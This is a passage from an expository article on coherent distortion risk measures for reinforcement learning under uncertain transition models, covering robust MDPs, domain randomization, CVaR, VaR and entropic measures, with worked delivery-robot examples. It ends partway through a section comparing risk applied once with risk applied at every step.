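# Coherent distortion risk measures over uncertain transition models in reinforcement learning

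## The problem of an uncertain transition model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent often learns in a model of the environment where it will eventually act. Engineers train walking robots in simulators, where a fall does no damage. Medical researchers fit a model of disease progression to past records because they cannot try out treatment policies on patients. The real environment may respond to the agent's actions differently than the model does.

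Coherent distortion risk measures are one way to prepare for an uncertain transition model. The designer specifies a range of ways the environment might behave, assigns each a probability, and scores a policy by a weighted average of its results, giving bad cases more weight than their probabilities. This approach falls between two older ones, which use either the plain average or only the worst case.

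### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a transition model $p$. The transition model gives the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

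A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. A policy and a transition model together produce a random stream of rewards, and the expected discounted return is

$$J_{p,r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big].$$

The value function $V(s)$ is the same quantity for a run that starts in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

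$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right],$$

so the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. That sum is the Bellman target, and learning algorithms move their estimate of $V(s)$ towards it. When $p$ is known, this is a comfortable situation. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that repeated use of the equation converges on the right values, and that some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting point.

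*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of uncertainty in $p$ with a two-state example. The agent earns 1 for every step it spends in the state Start. After each step it stays there with probability $x$, and otherwise moves to End and earns nothing more. The Bellman equation for the value of Start is $V = 1 + \gamma x V$, so $V = 1/(1-\gamma x)$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the value is 1 if $x=0$, about 1.33 if $x=1/2$, and 2 if $x=1$. If $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average value is $2\ln 2$, about 1.39, whereas plugging in the average $x$ gives 1.33. The two differ because value is generally a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so replacing an uncertain model with a single best estimate can give the wrong answer even when only the average value matters.

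Many tasks also have something to keep within limits, such as energy use or time spent in a dangerous position. A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $B$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B,$$

where $J_{p,c}$ is the expected discounted cost. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with this form. They point out that existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning check the budget only in the training environment. A policy that has learned to spend nearly all of $B$ there has little room left if the real transition model turns out slightly worse.

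### What the agent does not know

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the transition model is known exactly. For example, a robot crossing a wet floor may slip on one run and not on the next, even though the probability of slipping is the same both times. The expectation in $J$ averages over this uncertainty, while the risk-averse objectives studied in a separate literature on MDPs penalize it.

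Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the transition probabilities themselves. An engineer who has watched a robot take twenty steps on a floor has a rough estimate of how often it slips, and watching a few thousand more steps would make that estimate more precise.

There is also mismatch that more training data cannot remove, because the data come from the wrong environment or from a simulator that leaves something out. For example, more steps on one floor don't help if the robot will work on a different one. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the usual sources of mismatch in robotics: errors in mass, inertia, friction and compliance, and actuator errors in gains, torque limits, backlash and delay. Small errors can also grow, since an early mistake takes the robot into a state that its training did not cover, where its next action is worse.

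Model uncertainty, in the broad sense, means not knowing which transition model will hold when the policy is used, whether because of limited data or mismatch. Queeney and Benosman use the term only for uncertainty due to mismatch. Their narrower usage is practical because the right response to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, is often to collect more. When the agent uses the policy, however, both kinds of uncertainty have much the same effect.

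### A distribution over transition models

A model distribution $\mu$ assigns probabilities to the candidate transition models. For example, if the friction coefficient is unknown, each possible value produces its own transition model $p$, so beliefs about friction define a distribution over $p$. A policy's expected return $J_{p,r}(\pi)$ is then a random variable, because it depends on which $p$ is drawn from $\mu$. Its randomness reflects only model uncertainty, since the expectation already averages over the aleatoric uncertainty within each model.

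Most of the theory adds an assumption called rectangularity, which says that the uncertain transition probabilities at different state-action pairs are independent of one another, so $\mu = \prod_{s,a} \mu_{s,a}$. Friction violates this assumption, because if the robot slips in one place due to worn wheels, it will slip everywhere.

In a small example from Grand-Clément, a single unknown number between 0 and 1 governs the transitions out of two states. The agent does worst in one state when the number is 1 and in the other when it is 0, and no real environment can have both. A rectangular set that covers the same range in each state still contains this combination, so anyone planning for the worst case prepares for an environment that cannot exist.

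Researchers accept this because rectangularity makes computation easier. The worst model can be found one state at a time, and a version of the Bellman equation still holds. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a given policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. A weaker form of the assumption requires independence between states but lets the actions within a state share their uncertainty. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), this form gives less conservative results but makes the problems harder to solve.

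### Averaging over the models

Domain randomization is the averaging approach, and roboticists use it widely. The engineer defines a family of simulators that differ in masses, friction coefficients, sensor noise and so on, draws one at random at the start of each training episode, and trains the policy to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}[J_{p,r}(\pi)]$.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects with an accuracy of about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead, varying mass, friction, damping and latency, and their policy pushed objects on a real robot with no further training. That same year, however, Tan and colleagues found that randomizing the dynamics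 was not enough for a four-legged robot. They first had to improve their model of its actuators, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

Theory also supports averaging, at least in simple systems. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, randomization over a well-chosen distribution reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. The paper's bound for worst-case control is looser, and the paper conjectures that this reflects a real difference caused by the conservatism of worst-case control.

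Averaging over transition models does not guarantee a minimum level of performance. A policy can raise its average by doing slightly better under many likely models while failing badly under a rare one. Queeney and Benosman likewise note that domain randomization works well in practice but has no robustness guarantee. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization can help when the real system falls inside or near the training range, but it offers no guarantee outside that range.

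Widening the range too far can make the policy less accurate. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot's forward-speed error was 0.20 m/s with tuned ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from one platform and the ranges were chosen partly for nominal accuracy. Still, they show that a plain average over models can produce timid behaviour when those models differ enough.

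### Preparing for the worst model

A robust MDP does without probabilities. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition models, for instance all those whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of the estimated ones, and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_{p,r}(\pi).$$

One can read this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives that policy the lowest return. The idea goes back to 1973. It is attractive because it guarantees that, if the true model lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's return will be at least the computed worst case.

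Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), noted that a worst-case policy may be mediocre under every model in the set, that the policy depends heavily on the set, which the designer often chooses by an ad hoc rule, and that the best estimate gets no special treatment even when it is probably close to the truth. They measured the trade-off on a machine-maintenance problem with uncertain running costs. The policy that was best for the estimated costs had an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy lowered the worst-case cost to 25.68 but raised the expected cost to 18.76, a change of about 12% in each. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the worst case is, which a robust MDP cannot represent.

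In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy and the value function, the algorithm has to search for the worst environment throughout training, which is difficult in practice. Researchers approximate this search with many simulators, or with another network that learns to interfere with the policy, but neither is attractive when the training data come from a real machine.

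In both formulas the policy may also depend on what has happened so far, and this can matter a great deal. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models. In one, the first action leads to a rewarding state and the second to a worthless one, and in the other the reverse is true. A policy that behaves the same way at every visit can do no better than choose each action with equal probability, which gives a worst-case return of about 2.37 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that chooses this way only once, sees where the action leads and then sticks with the action that works raises the return to about 4.29. Much of the work on robust training, including Queeney and Benosman's, nevertheless considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, because they are far easier to train and store.

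### Two routes

The two approaches disagree in this made-up example. A delivery robot can take route A or route B, and its designer considers five transition models equally likely. Each entry below is a route's expected return under one model, averaged over the chance events within that model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
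| Route B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 70 |

By the mean, A is better, 80 to 72. By the worst case, B is better, 70 to 50.

Both criteria ignore much of the information in the table. A route worth exactly 80 under every model would have the same mean as A, though most people would consider it safer. The worst-case criterion ignores even more. It would still rank B above A if model 5 had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, or if A were worth ten times as much under the other four models.

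The right choice seems to depend on what a return of 50 means to the owner. A is fine if it means a late parcel, but perhaps not if it means the robot ends up in the canal. A reasonable rule for deciding between the extremes would take account of all five numbers and their probabilities, and would let the designer set how much the bad ones count.

### Where the idea came from

This question arose first in finance and insurance, where a bank or insurer has to summarize an uncertain loss in one number, called a risk measure, before deciding how much capital to hold against it. One of the best known risk measures is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a method for optimizing it in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000.

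Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010) gave an early answer for MDPs. It ranks policies by the highest return that each meets or exceeds with a chosen probability, say 80%, over the uncertain models. In the example, A returns at least 80 under four of the five models and B at least 71, so A ranks higher, and would even if its return under the fifth model were zero. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that this criterion is the same as value-at-risk in finance, and that setting the probability to 100% gives the robust problem. Optimizing this criterion is NP-hard in general.

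*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) addresses the case where the designer may not trust any single distribution over models. It optimizes for the worst case within a set of distributions. EPOpt, a 2017 method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, applied conditional value-at-risk to robot training by optimizing it over an ensemble of simulators. In He and Xu's judgment, this kind of caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

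In 2023, Queeney and Benosman combined these lines of work by applying the whole class of coherent distortion risk measures to a distribution over transition models, within a constrained MDP. They trained the policy on data from a single environment. More recently, Benyamine and colleagues expressed the older treatments in a single formula, in which a policy's score is $\rho(J_{p,r}(\pi))$ with $p$ drawn from $\mu$. Averaging, worst-case planning and percentile optimization correspond to different choices of the risk measure $\rho$.

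## Choosing the risk measure

Using a score of the form $\rho(J_{p,r}(\pi))$ requires choosing a risk measure $\rho$. Distortion risk measures replace the models' probabilities with new weights before averaging the policy's performance across models. Each model's weight depends on its original probability and on how badly the policy performs under it compared with the other models.

### The formula

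Most of the theory comes from finance and deals with costs, so a larger $\rho$ is worse. For a random reward $Z$, Queeney and Benosman use $\rho^+(Z) = -\rho(-Z)$, which turns the reward into a cost, measures its risk and turns the result back into a reward. Sign conventions also differ between papers. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) let $X$ be a bank's net worth, so the loss is $-X$ and adding cash lowers the risk.

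Let $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ be the $u$-quantile of a cost $Z$, the level that $Z$ stays at or below with probability $u$. Take a distortion function $g$, which increases from $g(0)=0$ to $g(1)=1$. The distortion risk measure is then

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 F_Z^{-1}(u)\, d\tilde g(u), \qquad \tilde g(u) = 1 - g(1-u).$$

In words, $g(u)$ is the total weight on the worst fraction $u$ of cases. If $g(0.2)=0.5$, the worst fifth of the models counts for half of the score. For $n$ equally likely models, ranked from worst to best, the integral becomes a weighted sum in which the model at rank $i$ has weight

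$$w_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right).$$

The same weights give an estimate when the $n$ models are random samples from $\mu$.

The function $g(u)=\min(u/0.4,\,1)$ gives conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) with tail fraction $q=0.4$. The weights for five models are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. In the delivery example, route A's returns, from worst to best, are 50, 80, 85, 90 and 95, so its score is $(50+80)/2 = 65$. Route B has the higher score, $(70+71)/2 = 70.5$.

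### Six properties

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argued that robots need those four and two more. For costs $Z$ and $Z'$, the six are:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every case, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ |
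| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z+c) = \rho(Z)+c$ for any constant $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta Z) = \beta\rho(Z)$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ |
| Convexity | For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the mixed cost $tZ + (1-t)Z'$ has a risk of at most $t\rho(Z) + (1-t)\rho(Z')$ |
| Comonotonic additivity | $\rho(Z+Z') = \rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ if $Z$ and $Z'$ never move in opposite directions from one case to another |
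| Law invariance | If $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution, then $\rho(Z) = \rho(Z')$ |

The first four define coherence. Many authors list subadditivity, $\rho(Z+Z') \le \rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$, in place of convexity, which makes no difference once positive homogeneity holds.

An agent whose risk measure lacks monotonicity can choose a policy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Majumdar and Pavone show this for the mean plus the variance, a popular score in robotics. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first scores $2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75$ and the second $2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375$, so a robot minimizing this score picks the second. Raising the lowest cost reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

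Without translation invariance, a fixed fee that applies whatever the agent does can change its decision. Suppose an agent minimizes the expected square of its cost. It prefers a certain cost of 6 to an even chance of 0 or 10, because 36 is less than 50. Add a fee of 20 to everything and it prefers the gamble, because $(20^2+30^2)/2 = 650$ is less than $26^2 = 676$. (Mean-variance passes this test, although Majumdar and Pavone's table of properties credits it with law invariance alone.)

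Positive homogeneity says that the choice of units shouldn't matter. It also has a technical use in reinforcement learning, together with translation invariance. The immediate reward $r$ is a known constant and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a scale factor, so for a random next-state value $V'$

$$r + \gamma\,\rho^+(V') = \rho^+(r + \gamma V').$$

Queeney and Benosman use this identity to apply the risk measure directly to the Bellman target.

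Convexity matters for hedging, as a third route shows. Route C returns 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 under models 1 to 5, which are B's returns in the opposite order. If the robot tosses a coin once to choose between A and C, its expected return under each model is the average of the two routes' returns: 82.5, 80.5, 78.5, 76.5 and 62. CVaR at $q=0.4$ is then 69.25. This is better than 67.75, the average of the two routes' separate scores, because C does best under the model where A does worst. A measure that isn't convex can rate such a mixture worse than either route alone, in which case an agent using it would avoid the hedge.

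A coin toss between A and B, by contrast, provides no hedge, because both routes do best under model 1 and worst under model 5, with the same order in between. Comonotonic additivity and positive homogeneity therefore make the mixture's score exactly 67.75. Some coherent measures lack comonotonic additivity and can lower the risk score even when there is no hedge. One example, given in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, is the standard semi-deviation, which adds to the mean a penalty for costs above it. If one cost is 0, 0 and 3 in three equally likely cases and another is 0, 3 and 3, their risks are about 2.15 and 2.82, which add up to 4.97, but the risk of their sum is only 4.73.

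Law invariance gives B and C the same score, since they have the same five returns with the same probabilities. Without it, the score would also depend on which model is the bad one, as well as on how bad and how likely it is. A designer might want this if regulators ask about model 5 in particular. However, dropping law invariance makes scores harder to interpret, as Benyamine and colleagues also note, and the designer can usually express such a concern through the rewards or $\mu$.

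Every distortion measure has all of these properties except, in some cases, convexity. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) includes the converse theorem that, under mild technical conditions, every monotone, translation-invariant, comonotonic additive and law-invariant measure comes from some function $g$. It also lists $g$ for several common measures.

### Why the distortion function must be concave

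A distortion measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. For the weights, this means that $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$, so a worse case never counts for less than a better one of equal probability.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that $w_{i+1} > w_i$ for some rank $i$. Take a cost $Z$ equal to $b$ at rank $i$ and to a slightly smaller number $a$ at rank $i+1$. Let $Z'$ be the same cost with those two cases swapped. The two have the same distribution and therefore the same risk. Their half-and-half mixture costs $(a+b)/2$ in both cases, and a line of algebra gives

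$$\rho\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}Z + \tfrac{1}{2}Z'\right) - \rho(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{i+1}-w_i)(b-a) > 0.$$

The mixture is less spread out than either part and still looks riskier, so convexity fails.

Suppose the weights never increase from the worst case to the best. Then the largest cost gets the largest weight, the next largest cost gets the next largest weight, and so on. No other assignment of these weights to the cases gives a higher weighted average, so the risk measure is the maximum of the weighted averages over all assignments. For a mixture of $Z$ and $Z'$, the assignment that attains the maximum gives an average of at most $\rho(Z)$ for $Z$ and at most $\rho(Z')$ for $Z'$. The risk of the mixture is therefore at most the same mixture of $\rho(Z)$ and $\rho(Z')$, so the risk measure is convex. The robustness guarantee for coherent measures follows from the same reasoning, since these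 measures equal a worst-case average over reweighted versions of $\mu$.

Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, proved the equivalence for general distributions. They also proved that a strictly concave $g$, one with no straight stretches, is necessary and sufficient for the risk measure to always score a random return strictly better than any return it dominates in the second-order sense. One return dominates another in this sense if everyone with an increasing, concave utility function weakly prefers it.

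CVaR lacks this stronger property because its $g$ is flat beyond $q$. If A's three best returns all fell to 80, its CVaR at $q=0.4$ would still be 65. A policy could therefore lose much of its performance under the good models during training without any change in its score. This seems to me a more practical worry than most that the axioms address.

### Mixtures of CVaRs

Every coherent distortion measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. With $n$ equally likely models, CVaR at $q=j/n$ puts weight $1/j$ on each of the $j$ worst. Any non-increasing set of weights is then a mixture of these, in which CVaR at $q=j/n$ has the share

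$$m_j = j\,(w_j - w_{j+1}), \qquad w_{n+1}=0.$$

The shares are non-negative because the weights never increase, and they add up to 1.

For example, $g(u)=1-(1-u)^2$ gives five models the weights 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The corresponding CVaR shares are 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20. Route A's CVaRs at the five tail fractions are 50, 65, 71.67, 76.25 and 80, and their average, weighted by these shares, is 72. Applying the original weights directly to A's returns also gives 72.

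Föllmer and Weber give the continuous version. If $m$ is the probability distribution of the tail fraction in the mixture, the slope of $g$ at $t$ is $\int_{(t,1]} s^{-1}\,m(ds)$. This slope falls as $t$ rises, so every mixture produces a concave $g$, and every concave $g$ comes from exactly one mixture. Choosing a coherent distortion measure therefore means choosing how much weight to give each tail fraction.

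### The main candidates

The table applies the common choices to the two routes. The fifth column gives the weight on model 5, which has a probability of 0.2 and is the worst model for both routes.

| Measure | $g(u)$ | Route A | Route B | Weight on model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $u$ | 80 | 72 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, $q=0.6$ | $\min(u/0.6,\,1)$ | 71.7 | 71 | 0.33 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at $q=0.4$ | $\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12\min(u/0.4,\,1)$ | 72.5 | 71.25 | 0.35 |
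| Expected worst of 2 draws | $1-(1-u)^2$ | 72 | 71.2 | 0.36 |
| Wang transform, $\eta=0.75$ | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75)$ | 68.7 | 71.1 | 0.46 |
| Expected worst of 3 draws | $1-(1-u)^3$ | 66.8 | 70.8 | 0.49 |
| CVaR, $q=0.4$ | $\min(u/0.4,\,1)$ | 65 | 70.5 | 0.50 |
| Worst case | 1 for every $u>0$ | 50 | 70 | 1.00 |

A has the better score in the first four rows and B in the last four. B's score barely changes because its returns are close together, and nearly all of the change comes from A's return of 50.

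CVaR is the easiest of these to explain to someone who has to approve the robot, because it is just the average over the worst $q$ of the models. Between $q=0.4$ and $q=0.6$, A scores $85 - 8/q$ and B scores $72 - 0.6/q$, so the choice flips at $q = 7.4/13$, or about 0.57. CVaR also has a convenient form as a minimization,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z) = \min_z \left\{ z + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-z,\,0)\big] \right\},$$

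which lets an optimizer search for the policy and the threshold $z$ together.

The notation for CVaR's level varies between papers. Majumdar and Pavone use $\alpha$ for the tail fraction $q$. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) apply a distortion to an agent's beliefs over models, and their distortion function for CVaR has $\alpha = 1-q$. But they also write that $\alpha=1$ gives the expected value, which fits $\alpha = q$. It is therefore safer to check each paper's formula than to rely on the symbol.

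The Wang transform uses every model. With $\eta=0.75$, its weights from worst to best are 0.4635, 0.2268, 0.1519, 0.1021 and 0.0557. The choice between the routes changes near $\eta=0.59$. For a normally distributed cost with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Wang transform equals $m+\eta\sigma$, which allows a rough comparison with other measures. For normal costs, $\eta=0.75$ is about as cautious as CVaR at $q=0.53$, while the expected worst of two draws corresponds to $\eta=0.56$ and the expected worst of three to $\eta=0.85$.

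Unlike CVaR alone, a mixture of the mean and CVaR gives the good models some weight, but it adds a second parameter. With $q=0.4$, A is preferred when the mean's weight in the mixture exceeds about 0.41.

The expected worst of $k$ draws scores a policy by its worst return among $k$ models drawn independently from $\mu$, averaged over many repetitions. The value of $k$ need not be a whole number. Cherny and Madan proposed this measure in 2009 as MINVAR.

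These measures also differ in how much weight they give very rare models. The worst case doesn't depend on the models' probabilities at all. CVaR multiplies a model's probability by at most $1/q$, and the expected worst of $k$ draws multiplies it by at most $k$. The Wang transform's multiplier is $\exp(-\eta\,\Phi^{-1}(u)-\eta^2/2)$, which grows without limit as $u$ approaches 0, but slowly. With $\eta=0.75$, it is only about 7.7 at $u=0.001$.

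### Why value-at-risk fails

The 95% value-at-risk (VaR) of a cost is the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most 5%. Suppose two independent faults each have a 4% probability and cost 100 if they occur. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, because 4% is below 5%. The probability of at least one fault is $1-0.96^2 = 7.84\%$, so the 95% VaR of the total cost is 100. This is more than the sum of the individual VaRs, which violates subadditivity. CVaR at $q=0.05$ gives 80 for each fault and 103.2 for the total, well below the sum of 160.

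For VaR, the distortion function $g$ is 0 up to the tail fraction and 1 beyond it, so all the weight falls on a single quantile and none on worse outcomes. This step function is far from concave, and a distortion risk measure is coherent only if $g$ is concave.

VaR also ignores how high costs are in the tail. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a policy costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an alternative costs 1, 1.99 or $10^{10}$ with the same probabilities. VaR with a tail probability of 0.3 is 2 for the first policy and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR chooses the second despite its 0.2 probability of costing $10^{10}$. Percentile optimization has the same weakness when it ranks policies over uncertain models.

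Whether VaR fails to be convex depends on the distribution. Föllmer and Weber point out that, for jointly normal positions and tail probabilities up to one half, VaR equals the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is convex. They also note that CVaR is the smallest convex, law-invariant measure that is never below VaR at the same level. CVaR is therefore a natural replacement for someone who likes VaR but wants a measure that rewards hedging.

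### The entropic measures

Control theorists often use the entropic risk measure,

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The entropic risk measure approaches the mean as $\theta$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $\theta$ grows. It is convex but, as *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes, not positively homogeneous, so it isn't coherent. With $\theta=0.1$, route A scores 65.1 and route B scores 71.9, so B ranks higher. If the same returns are recorded in units of ten (9.5, 9.0 and so on) and $\theta$ stays at 0.1, A scores 7.87 and B scores 7.20, so A ranks higher. Engineers often rescale rewards to help a neural network train, and they would have to rescale $\theta$ as well.

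Entropic value-at-risk removes this dependence by minimizing over $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_q(Z) = \inf_{\theta>0}\; \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]}{q}.$$

If the costs double, the best $\theta$ halves and the risk value doubles. The resulting measure is coherent and law-invariant, but it lacks comonotonic additivity, so no single $g$ produces it. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) expresses measures in this family as the maximum over a set of CVaR mixtures, and the maximizing mixture depends on the cost. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, shows that there is a best measure among the comonotonic additive ones that never exceed the entropic value-at-risk.

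Entropic value-at-risk is more conservative than CVaR at the same level. At $q=0.4$ it gives A about 56.2 and B about 70.3, whereas CVaR gives 65 and 70.5. It is a reasonable choice if coherence is the only requirement, but it has no fixed rank weights, so the simple calculation they allow is unavailable.

### The case for the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone argue from an imaginary Robot Certification Agency, which requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause before it may operate. The size of the deposit is $\rho(Z)$. Most of the properties then look like common sense. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every case, it needs at least as large a deposit. A known extra fee raises the deposit by the same amount, and changing the currency changes only the deposit's units. Majumdar and Pavone also point to a precedent in banking, where the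 Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

The argument assumes that costs are sums of money, but rewards in reinforcement learning are often numbers that an engineer has adjusted until, for example, a robot walks properly. Such numbers can't be deposited like money, and doubling them needn't mean that anything is twice as bad. The axioms still prevent some clear mistakes, such as choosing a dominated policy, but the analogy with a deposit no longer supports all six.

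A separate argument from decision theory bears more directly on uncertain models. Under the classical axioms of rational choice, a cautious agent averages a concave utility over known probabilities. Föllmer and Weber describe how Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened those axioms in 1989 to allow for unknown probabilities, which replaced the average with a coherent risk measure. In this theory, the concavity of the utility represents aversion to chance, and the convexity of the risk measure represents aversion to not knowing the probabilities. This matches the division between the expectation inside $J_{p,r}(\pi)$ and the risk measure outside it.

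### Objections

Positive homogeneity is the most doubted property. It implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size, which Föllmer and Weber call financially questionable. The same doubt applies to robots. If the friction estimate is wrong, it is wrong for every robot of the same design, so a fleet of a hundred loses a hundred times as much as one robot. A coherent measure treats the fleet as exactly a hundred times as risky, even if the owner could afford to lose one robot but would be bankrupted by losing a hundred. Convex risk measures such as the entropic one drop positive homogeneity, but then the discount factor can no longer be moved outside the risk measure. A designer who worries about ruin may therefore do better to keep homogeneity and account for ruin in the cost function.

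Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotonic additivity in low-level control. A humanoid's cost might be the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. This objection is weaker when the measure compares whole policies across models, because a robot can choose between two policies by tossing a coin.

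Another objection to concave distortion measures is that they can violate an expectation about correlated costs. *Coherent distortion risk measures* starts from this expectation, which is that when two pairs of costs have the same individual distributions, the pair with the higher covariance should have the riskier sum. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and each cost takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 once. One pairing is (3,3), (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), and another is (3,2), (2,3), (1,1) and (0,0). The second has the higher covariance, but CVaR at $q=0.25$ is higher for the first because its largest sum is 6, compared with 5 for the second. The objection is weak, because a designer who cares about the worst quarter of cases should also consider the first pairing riskier.

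Statisticians raise a harder problem, which is that some risk measures are not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some error function, averaged over observed outcomes, is smallest at the quantity's true value. The mean is elicitable because it minimizes average squared error, so a network trained on squared error learns a mean. According to Föllmer and Weber, the mean is the only elicitable measure that is both coherent and comonotonic additive, at least for suitably regular error functions. A network therefore can't learn the CVaR of a return over models by minimizing a simple error on one observed return at a time. The training method has to compare several models for the same state and action, or estimate another quantity alongside the CVaR. Some researchers dispute how much elicitability matters for checking forecasts in finance, but it still limits how a network can be trained.

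Tail-sensitive measures also magnify mistakes in the tail. VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense that a small change to the distribution of the data has a small effect on the estimates, but convex law-invariant measures are not. Föllmer and Weber reply that convex measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail, and describe a graded index of robustness on which CVaR scores as high as a convex measure can. Bounded returns reduce the problem further, since no model can then produce an arbitrarily large loss. Errors in the tail are still magnified, though. If the designer's figure for A under model 5 is wrong by 10, A's mean changes by 2, but its CVaR at $q=0.4$ changes by 5.

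## Applying risk once or at every step

A designer can apply a risk measure once, to a policy's expected return over the whole run, or at every transition, inside the Bellman equation. Papers often call the first approach static and the second nested or dynamic. The safety margins they require can differ by a factor of ten, and for most risk measures only the nested approach works with standard MDP algorithms.

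### The two objectives

The delivery-route tables used the whole-return objective,

$$\max_\pi \; \rho^+_{p\sim\mu}\big(J_{p,r}(\pi)\big),$$

which assumes that a single transition model, drawn from $\mu$ before the run begins, holds until the end.

The every-step objective changes the Bellman equation instead:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho^+_{p\sim\mu_{s,a}}\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

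This differs from the ordinary equation only by the $\rho^+$ in front of the next-state average. The $V(s')$ on the right contains the same adjustment for the following step, so unrolling the equation nests a risk measure at every later step of the run. Queeney and Benosman train policies with this form. Benyamine and colleagues study a variant that averages over the policy's actions and then applies the risk measure once per state. The two versions agree whenever the policy picks a single action in each state.

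The every-step equation uses the same distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ each time the agent returns to a state, regardless of what happened there before, as if a new model were drawn at every transition. This describes gusts of wind fairly well but worn wheels poorly, because the wear stays the same from step to step.

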